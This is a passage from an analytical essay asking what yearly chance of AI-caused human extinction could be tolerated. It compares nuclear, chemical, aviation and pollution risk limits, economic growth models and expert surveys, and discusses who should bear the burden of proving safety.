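A risk of 1% a year would exceed every limit in the table. If Hubinger is roughly right, AI risk is too high whichever precedent we use, and the choice only affects how far it exceeds the limit.

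### Limits on individual risk

Six rows use limits on individual risk. Extinction would kill everyone, so its yearly probability can't exceed the limit for one person. The result is only an upper bound, because the same limit also has to cover any other way AI might kill that person, such as a cyberattack on a hospital.

These rows are the most reliable because they apply each rule only to the harm it was written for, one person's death. But they don't account for how many people die together. Koessler and colleagues point out that the choice of risk criterion can reflect an ethical viewpoint. An individual limit suits someone who mainly wants nobody to bear an unfair share of risk, while an F-N criterion suits someone who cares about the total harm.

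The two rows for workers show how loose a limit can be, but almost nobody exposed to AI would be paid to take the risk.

The American nuclear limit is easy to misread. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for managing risks from AI, says in its main text that plants must keep the risk of deaths from reactor accidents below 0.1%, but a footnote explains that this means 0.1% of certain other risks. Anyone who missed the footnote would allow a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, which is 2,000 times too high.

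### Extending F-N lines to eight billion deaths

Extinction would cause 160 million times as many deaths as the accident in HSE's marker. With a slope of −1, it would therefore have to be 160 million times rarer to be tolerable, or once in 800 billion years. With a slope of −2, it would have to be (160 million)² times rarer.

The Dutch rule is 500 times stricter than HSE's marker for an accident that kills 50 people. For extinction, the Dutch rule's steeper slope makes it 80 billion times stricter than the marker extended with a slope of −1.

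No developer could show that a system met any of these limits. If a flawed safety argument leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the developer would need the chance of a flaw to be below about 1 in 800 million to meet even the loosest of the three. By comparison, Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results. Humanity already lives with much larger risks than these limits allow. Kent cites a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million that an asteroid ten kilometres across will hit the Earth, which is 8,000 times the loosest limit.

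Regulators don't always treat these lines as firm limits, even for chemical plants. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major hazard sites, states a policy of not enforcing risk reduction where the risk is purely societal. HSE instead asks operators to take cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily. It would be odd to treat the marker as a strict limit for AI when it is only advisory for the plants it was written for.

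With a slope of −1, HSE's marker allows 0.01 expected deaths a year, however many people an event kills. Kent suggested a looser limit for a particle collider, with expected deaths well below one. For eight billion people, the chance of extinction would have to be well below 1 in 8 billion.

But many useful activities cause far more than one death. A 1 in 200,000 yearly chance of extinction comes to 40,000 expected deaths a year, about as many as die on American roads, and people tolerate those deaths because they want to drive. A regulator can therefore use a slope of −1 to trade likelihood against severity, but not to decide how many expected deaths AI's benefits would justify.

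A slope of −2 is harder to defend at this scale, because the Dutch rule gives no reason to think that the extra disruption from larger disasters keeps growing at the same rate up to eight billion deaths.

Neither slope reflects what many people think is special about extinction. A line with a slope of −1 allows an event that kills 7.2 billion people to be only 11% more likely than one that kills all eight billion. People who care about future generations would think the second event far worse, but an F-N line is based only on the number of deaths.

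### Hours and copies

The airliner row uses the FAA's limit for a single type of failure. The corresponding limit for all system failures combined is one in 10 million per hour, or about 1 in 1,140 a year. Hubinger's estimate is still about 11 times that limit.

The permitted risk is far higher if every copy of a model gets its own allowance. With a million copies, each allowed a one in a billion chance of causing extinction every hour, the total risk would be about 1 in 1,000 an hour. Humanity could expect to last about six weeks, and would have roughly a 1 in 6,400 chance of surviving the year. Even with only about 1,140 copies, the rule would permit a 1% chance of extinction a year.

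Hubinger's estimate would meet a regulator's limit only if the limit applied to each copy of an AI system separately, which makes no sense for extinction. The FAA can set a limit per plane because the other planes keep flying after one crashes. If any copy of an AI system could kill everyone, the limit has to cover all the copies together.

### Models that weigh growth against extinction

Unlike the calculations above, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) puts a value on what AI might provide. ("P(doom)" is the probability that AI causes human extinction or something similar.) The paper models a planner who acts for all of humanity and decides whether to build AI that takes over the running of the economy. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without this AI and much faster with it, but building it brings a one-off chance that everyone dies immediately.

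The planner should accept any chance of extinction up to the point where the two choices are equally good. If W₀ is total welfare without the AI and W₁ is total welfare if the AI works as intended, that point is

p = 1 − W₀ / W₁

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. The model represents this with a risk-aversion parameter, which is higher when extra consumption matters less. The middle column gives Growiec and Prettner's results for 30% growth, with future welfare discounted by 3% a year. The last column gives new results calculated with their formula.

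| Risk aversion | Tolerable one-off risk, as published | If people today consume 100 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.54% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which they say most empirical estimates support. Their text gives the result for 1.5 as 0.0028%, but this seems to be a misprint, since their table has 0.0028, or 0.28%. Above 1, welfare has an upper limit however much the economy grows, so the planner won't risk much for more growth. At 1 or below, welfare has no upper limit, so enough growth can justify almost any risk.

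The 0.28% depends heavily on how close people already are to the ceiling. The published results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, which would result from measuring consumption in dollars a year and setting subsistence at one dollar. People that far above subsistence have almost nothing left to gain from growth. If people today consume only 100 times subsistence, the tolerable risk rises to 6.2%, which is 22 times the published figure but still below Hubinger's 10%.

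On the assumptions that give 0.28%, the discounting also has the odd consequence that the planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At 3% a year, everything after that date makes up only 0.28% of total welfare, so in the model certain extinction in 196 years is no worse than a 0.28% chance of extinction now. Anyone who finds it appalling to accept certain extinction in 196 years therefore has reason to distrust the 0.28% figure.

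Growiec and Prettner also warn that the decision may fall to a few politicians and company heads with an unusually low aversion to existential risk. The rows for 0.7 and 1 partly reflect that possibility, showing the risk such people might accept on everyone's behalf rather than the risk everyone would accept.

In this model AI makes people richer but doesn't help them live longer. The economist Charles Jones considered both effects in a 2024 paper, where AI raised growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that paper's finding that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. This is presumably because the value of each additional year of life falls more slowly than the value of each additional car. Bostrom's break-even figure of 97% comes from a similar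 assumption about long lives.

In the 2025 paper, Jones takes the development of AI as given and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. Even with no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output on safety each year of the decade. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its output to limit Covid, which carried a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

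This calculation resembles ALARP more than an upper limit, because it determines how far to reduce a risk that society has already decided to take. But Jones's value of life, $10 million, can also give a limit. Average consumption in the United States is about $56,000 a year. If AI were worth one extra year's consumption to each American, it would justify a one-off risk of about 0.56%. To justify 10%, it would have to be worth about $1 million each. This limit is rough because agencies use the $10 million figure for small risks, and most people would want far more than ten times as much money to accept a 10% risk of death as to accept a 1% risk.

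### What experts have estimated

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that when Hubinger gave his estimate, he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considered current risks low. Spreading his 10% evenly over the decade therefore probably overstates the danger this year and understates it later. If all the risk fell in the second five years, it would be about 2% a year during that period.

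Some researchers have given higher figures. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

Surveys mostly produce lower figures. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun gives the lowest estimate, which Growiec and Prettner list as below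 0.01%.

The table converts these to yearly figures. It spreads the last six rows over 75 years, which is a guess for the 2023 survey because its question had no time period.

| Who | Estimate | Per year | Limits on individual risk that it would meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 70% in three years | 1 in 3 | none |
| Hubinger | over 10% in ten years | 1 in 100 | none |
| Worried experts | 20% by 2100 | 1 in 340 | none |
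| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% (median) | 1 in 1,500 | British workers |
| AI experts, earlier forecasting tournament | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,500 | British workers |
| Skilled forecasters, same tournament | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | British workers and public |
| Sceptics | 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 60,000 | British workers and public, OSHA |
| LeCun | below 0.01% | below 1 in 750,000 | the same three, and perhaps stricter ones |

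The estimates don't all describe the same event. The 2023 survey's estimate also includes permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, so the chance of extinction alone should be lower. Growiec and Prettner list Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10% to 25%, but the 25% he gave Axios was for things going "really, really badly". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a precise-looking probability can hide large differences between assessments unless the time period, endpoint and assumptions are clear.

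### Where the choice of precedent decides the matter

The choice of precedent matters for anyone who estimates the yearly risk of extinction at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2 million, which is a chance of between about 7% and 0.004% over 75 years. A higher risk would exceed every limit on individual risk in the table, and a lower one would meet all of them except the strict end of the EPA's range.

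Many serious estimates fall within the range. The skilled forecasters' figure is half the British limit for the public but 50 times the Dutch limit and 100 times the NRC's. For someone who believes those forecasters, whether the risk is tolerable depends on whether AI should be held to the limit for British factories or the one for American reactors. Even LeCun's figure would exceed the F-N lines, unless he meant a number millions of times smaller than 0.01%.

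For catastrophes smaller than extinction, whether AI risk meets a limit can also depend on how fast AI progresses. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If such a catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of people, each person's yearly risk would be about 1 in 37,000 with slow progress and 1 in 7,000 with rapid progress. Only the slow-progress risk would meet the British limit for the public.

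### If the estimates are unreliable

There are good reasons to distrust all these numbers. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers to the 2023 survey ran from 0% to 70%. Sources can disagree even about one person's estimate. Axios gives Hinton's as 10% to 20%, while Growiec and Prettner put it at about 50%. Kauk also put the survey's question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%, but thinks their answers probably reflected what people had written.

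Someone who doubts Hubinger's estimate of 1% a year can still have an estimate of their own that exceeds these limits. Suppose they think there is only a one in ten chance that he is right, and that otherwise the risk is zero. Their own estimate should then be 0.1% a year, ten times the British limit for the public. To get below that limit, they would have to be more than 99% sure that he is wrong, and to get below the NRC's limit, more than 99.995% sure.

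Hubinger studies the problem for a living and many other researchers share his concern, so being 99% sure that he is wrong would require a good argument that AI is safe, beyond doubts about his motives or method. Still, anyone can name a frightening number, and nobody should delay a new phone because a stranger claims it will destroy the world. Axios also reports that critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours them. These are reasons to give the estimates less weight.

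Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers extremely high probabilities, just as it raises extremely low ones. Someone told that extinction is 95% likely should usually settle on a lower estimate, though it would have to be far lower to meet any of the limits in the table.

A company that says nobody can estimate the risk can't also claim it is below 1 in 10,000. The decision then depends on whether the law requires the company to prove safety, as with reactors and airliners, or the government to prove danger, as in the benzene case.

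## Whether inconsistent rules can still guide a limit for AI

The highest tolerable yearly chance of human extinction from AI ranges from 1 in 1,000 to about 10⁻²³, depending on which precedent is used. A sceptic can reasonably say that rules this far apart are no guide.

The origins of the limits support the sceptic. Two cancer researchers chose a number arbitrarily, British regulators got theirs by assuming that an airliner has 100 potentially catastrophic failures, and Congress set a limit of zero in a food law. Other regulators then copied some of these figures, and none of these people was considering a technology that might kill everyone.

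The limits also contradict one another, so anyone who cites one is ignoring others. An AI company could correctly quote Britain's limit for workers, and a campaigner could correctly quote the Dutch rule for large accidents. But if each picked the rule that suited them, the citation gives nobody else a reason to agree.

A deeper objection would apply even if every regulator used the same number. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) advised the NRC in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* that people choose between options, not between levels of risk, so "there is no single all-purpose number" for the risk a society accepts. Suppose a town puts up with a gas plant that poses a 1 in 100,000 risk because the alternative is cold houses. If someone then offers equally cheap heat at a tenth of the risk, the town should stop accepting the plant, even though it is no more dangerous than before.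 A risk of 1 in 100,000 was therefore never acceptable in itself, and a regulator who copies that figure into a rule for AI ignores the alternatives that led the town to tolerate it.

Fischhoff and colleagues compared this use of past decisions, which they called "bootstrapping", with expert judgement and formal analysis, and found none of the three reliable. Each tends to favour particular interests, so they considered choosing a method a political decision. The legal scholar Kaminski makes a similar complaint about recent AI laws in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, warning that risk regulation can disguise policy decisions as technical ones and usually assumes that people will use the technology and only need to make it safer. Asking which industry's limit AI should meet likewise assumes that some risk from AI is allowed, although a limit that no developer could meet would amount to a ban.

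So the sceptic is right that nobody can simply look up the limit for AI. But Fischhoff and colleagues recommended that agencies coordinate their decisions about different hazards to build "a legacy of dependable precedents".

### How sensible decisions become inconsistent

Regulators can set inconsistent limits without being foolish. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues argue in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001) that people who judge cases one at a time produce a pattern they would reject if they saw it as a whole.

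One reason is that people mostly compare a case with others of the same kind. An official setting a fine for an unsafe workplace thinks about other unsafe workplaces, not about the fine for harming an endangered species. People also struggle to translate a moral judgement into a number. In an earlier study, the researchers asked jury-eligible Texans to judge companies whose products had injured someone. On average, rich and poor people, and old and young, ranked the cases similarly. They agreed less about how much the companies should pay, because few people have a clear sense of whether reckless conduct deserves a penalty of $50,000 or $1 million.

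Sunstein and colleagues mainly studied punishments, but they also blame a lack of comparison for some of the large differences in what regulators spend to save a life. The translation problem probably affects risk limits too, and may explain why FDA officials found it hard to choose a number for drug residues in meat.

If the difficulty of translating judgments into numbers explains much of the disagreement, regulators' rankings of risks deserve more trust than their numbers. The rankings agree quite well. British and American regulators both allow workers more risk than the public, and the FAA allows small private planes more risk than airliners. In each case, the looser limit applies to people who chose the risk or earn money from it. Frontier AI would impose its risk on everyone, so its limit belongs near the strict end. But a ranking doesn't supply a number, and Sunstein and colleagues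 found less agreement when people ranked harms of different kinds.

### Tightening or loosening

Sunstein and colleagues propose "coherence commissions" to make decisions from different areas of law fit together. A commission for risk limits would find that Britain lets industrial plants impose far more risk on their neighbours than the Netherlands does. It could remove the inconsistency by tightening the British rule, loosening the Dutch one or moving both, but the inconsistency itself is not a reason to choose one of these over the others.

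When two limits are inconsistent, either one could be wrong, and people on both sides of the AI debate tend to overlook this. The argument that Americans can't object to AI because they put up with 40,000 road deaths a year is an equally good argument for safer roads. Likewise, if someone says that nobody would accept AI's risks from an airliner, a critic could reply that the rules for airliners are too strict. Rules can also be consistent and still be bad, as Sunstein and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a country could consistently let every industry kill one neighbour in 100 each year.

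Cost-effectiveness is a better guide to which rule should change. Suppose one safety rule prevents deaths at a cost of $1 million each and another at $100 million each. Moving $100 million from the second to the first would allow one death and prevent 100. This would loosen the second rule and tighten the first, so critics of inconsistent safety spending have no general reason to prefer lenient rules.

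For AI, the same reasoning could justify a lot of spending even if the risk is low. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of extinction, or 80,000 expected deaths a year, would be worth $800 billion a year. At $1 million a life, it would still be worth $80 billion a year. But this assumes the money would remove the risk, and nobody knows how much safety it would buy.

### Choosing a reference class before seeing its limit

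Someone could avoid being accused of picking a convenient number by deciding which features of a hazard matter before looking up the limit. The table compares the main cases on six features.

| | Worst single event | Can people correct a mistake? | Do those at risk consent? | Who benefits? | Evidence about the risk | Who sets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | perhaps thousands of deaths | partly | neighbours don't | electricity users | failure data and models | regulators |
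| Airliners | hundreds of deaths | yes, by grounding planes | passengers do | passengers | decades of flights | regulators |
| Pollution | many separate cancers | partly, if doctors notice | mostly not | producers and customers | animal tests and cautious models | regulators, under various laws |
| Surgery | one death | not for that patient | yes | the patient | thousands of operations | patient and surgeon |
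| Driverless cars | a few deaths in a crash | yes, by parking the fleet | pedestrians don't | road users | crash counts | legislators and officials |
| Brookhaven collider | extinction | no | no | science | theory and the Moon's survival | nobody |
| Frontier AI | extinction | no | no | perhaps everyone | expert judgement | mostly AI companies |

Frontier AI is most like the collider, but the collider had no risk limit that could be applied to AI. Among the hazards that do have limits, reactors are the closest match, because a bad accident could kill many people who never agreed to the risk. Surgery resembles AI mainly in how much it might benefit the people at risk. Driverless cars use similar technology but have little else in common with a system that could kill everyone.

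Imagining the limits swapped can help show whether people chose a precedent for the reason they give or for its limit. Suppose surgeons refused any operation with more than a one in a million risk of death, while regulators let reactors kill one neighbour in ten. Someone who compares AI to surgery because everyone will otherwise die of old age should still prefer surgery as the precedent, even though it would now forbid almost everything. If they would switch to reactors, they chose surgery because its limit was looser. The same check applies to people who prefer reactors because neighbours can't refuse the risk.

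People can apply this check to themselves, but a legislature couldn't enforce it, because everybody already knows that heart surgery is dangerous and flying is safe. People can choose a reference class without relying on its limit, but they still have to make a value judgement about how much each feature matters. AI is more comparable to surgery if benefits get more weight, and to reactors if consent does.

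Forecasters have a similar problem, which they call "reference-class tennis", where each side of an argument keeps returning to the comparison it prefers. In Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one chooses and combines the comparisons. His examples give an average of 6.7% over 50 years if AI is like a newly intelligent species arriving among other animals, but 0.005% if it is like other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons.

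Freitas-Groff doesn't find the objection very damaging, because some comparisons are more plausible than others and the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. It can also show which comparisons a proposed risk limit relies on. Anyone who wants to allow a 10% chance of extinction has to rely on a comparison with something like surgery, and others can then ask them about consent. But forecasters can learn from past forecasts which kinds of comparison tend to predict well, whereas no future event could show that the Dutch limit was correct and the British one wrong.

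### How much of the disagreement is justified

One reply to the sceptic is that the limits differ because the hazards do, and this explains much of the variation. Britain limits a worker's individual risk to 1 in 1,000 a year, while the strict end of the EPA's range is 1 in 70 million a year, a 70,000-fold difference. But workers are paid for their risk, and the EPA treats its strictest figure as an aim rather than a maximum.

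If we count only the maximum risk that a plant may impose on a member of the public, the limits still differ by a factor of 100, from 1 in 10,000 in Britain to 1 in a million in the Netherlands. The moral differences don't explain this gap, since people living near plants in the two countries are in much the same position. The gap may be smaller in practice, because Britain's ALARP rule often takes operators far below the maximum. The rest probably comes from history and from the difficulty of translating "very small" into a number.

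So the sceptic's argument is much weaker for individual risk than the full list of limits suggests. It remains strong for societal risk, where the gap between the British and Dutch limits widens with every tenfold increase in deaths.

### The loosest limit as an upper bound

People don't need to settle regulators' disagreement over limits if AI's risk exceeds all of them, as a 1% yearly chance of extinction would. Comparing AI's risk with the loosest limit also answers the charge of selective citation, because that limit is the most favourable to the other side.

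The argument depends on excluding surgery, where patients accept risks of 17% or more. Surgery is excluded because patients consent to it, which would be true whatever risk figure surgeons used. The argument also depends on AI's benefits not being vastly greater than those of other industries. A 1% risk is 100 times the British maximum. If the tolerable risk rises in proportion to the benefit, AI would have to benefit each person about 100 times as much as a chemical plant benefits its neighbours to justify a 1% risk.

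Enthusiasts could plausibly claim that AI offers the public larger benefits than other hazards do, since most people gain very little from a nearby factory and a cure for ageing would be worth much more. But they would then have to argue for those benefits, and could no longer say they were only asking for AI to be treated like other hazards. Meeting an upper bound also doesn't show that a risk is acceptable. A company that reduced its risk to 1 in 20,000 a year would meet the loosest limit for the public but still be well above the Dutch limit.

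### Agreement about who must prove what

Regulators often use similar procedures even when they set different numerical limits. For reactors, airliners and food additives, a company must first persuade an outside body that can refuse permission. Workplace chemicals are an exception, but the requirement covers reactors and airliners, which could kill many people in one accident.

A company should supply the evidence on whether its product is safe because it knows the product better than anyone else does, and someone else should judge that evidence because the company makes money if the answer is "safe". Regulators may have copied this procedure, as they copied their numerical limits, but these reasons for it don't depend on its history. No comparable reason favours a limit of 1 in a million over 1 in 500,000.

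The agreement doesn't cover everything called risk regulation. Kaminski distinguishes at least four models, including one in which companies mainly manage their own risks using voluntary standards. She thinks AI laws have mostly adopted lighter versions. Copying "the way other industries manage risk" could therefore leave out the part most worth copying, the outside judge.

Procedure can't entirely replace a numerical limit, because the judge needs to know how much safety to require. A numerical limit also doesn't work well without an independent judge. Koessler and colleagues think that fixing a limit in advance stops people from rationalizing whatever level of risk suits them, but may tempt companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. A company that assessed its own risk could meet any limit this way.

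### Asking people what they would tolerate

The last way to answer the sceptic is to set AI's limit directly. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked American security professionals how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. They did the survey for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, which invited 350 people and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87% of respondents had worked for the US government, typically for around ten years.

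For the survey, a catastrophe meant the deaths of at least 10 million people. The respondents disagreed widely about the highest acceptable probability:

- 35% put it below 1%.
- 26% put it at 5% or more, including 12% who put it at 20% or more.
- 24% were too uncertain to give a figure.

The remaining 15% or so presumably chose a figure between 1% and 5%. These figures look reckless compared with some limits for other hazards and fairly ordinary compared with others. The table spreads each tolerance over the 24 years to 2050, on the assumption that a catastrophe would kill exactly 10 million of the world's eight billion people. The last column uses HSE's marker for major accidents, extended to 10 million deaths along a line with a slope of −1, which would allow such an event once in a billion years.

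| Tolerance up to 2050 | Chance per year | Yearly risk to each person | How far it exceeds HSE's extended line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 1.9 million | 400,000 times |
| 5% | 1 in 480 | 1 in 380,000 | 2 million times |
| 20% | 1 in 120 | 1 in 96,000 | 8 million times |

Someone who tolerates a 1% chance of this catastrophe is within the Dutch limit on individual risk, and even a 20% chance is within the British one. Both figures are far above HSE's marker for societal risk. For a catastrophe of this size, whether almost any of these answers is acceptable depends on whether we apply an individual or a societal limit, so the upper-bound argument that works for extinction is little help here.

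The most widely quoted result is that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above their own limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, doesn't mention that this covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers about both the risk and their limit. Of those, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% put it in the same range and 39% put it lower. The full report says in places that most experts think the risk exceeds their limit, but only the 45%, about 25 people, clearly thought so. The 16% who chose the same range for both could be on either side of their limit. The result is worth knowing, but 25 people are a small basis for a claim about the national security community.

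The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey and was a partner in the project, has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The think tank says its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and two of the four authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute. A bigger problem is that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks, and they acknowledge that the sample probably has too many people who already see AI as an important issue. They also surveyed only Americans and asked about a benefit to America, although a catastrophe could kill people anywhere.

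The wording may also have affected the answers. Fischhoff and colleagues warned that people often have no settled view on new and complicated questions of risk, so small details of wording can change their responses. A 5% chance of killing 10 million people comes to 500,000 expected deaths. Some respondents who accepted 5% for the sake of "AI leadership" might have refused if the question had mentioned half a million deaths.

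The respondents agreed much more about what AI systems should never do. About 96% said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 70% opposed letting AI start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that deciding which actions to forbid, regardless of the odds of harm, may be more urgent than agreeing on a tolerable risk. Such bans would resemble the FAA's rule against single failures that can destroy a plane. But they are probably easier to agree on partly because they require people to give up little, and they can cover only dangers that somebody has thought of.

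One survey can't set a limit, but a public process could do better by giving people time and information. They would have to answer the questions Koessler and colleagues list, first deciding which kinds of harm the limit covers, and then how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on reducing the risk and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these. The 24% who gave no figure may have been the most careful respondents, since everyone was asked for a number before most of these questions were settled.

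Cost-benefit analysis involves the same choices but makes them less visible. In Growiec and Prettner's model, for example, the answer depends mostly on how risk-averse the planner is. The analysis also still relies partly on precedents, since Jones's value of a life comes from agencies that use it for ordinary hazards.

A citizens' panel would also need comparisons, because few people can judge how large a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year is. Its organisers could show it the limits for several hazards together, with the reasons for each, so that no single precedent had too much influence. This would also correct the habit, described by Sunstein and colleagues, of judging each hazard alone. A panel member who wanted AI to be as safe as flying but would accept a 1% chance of extinction would see that the two answers conflict and would have to change one.
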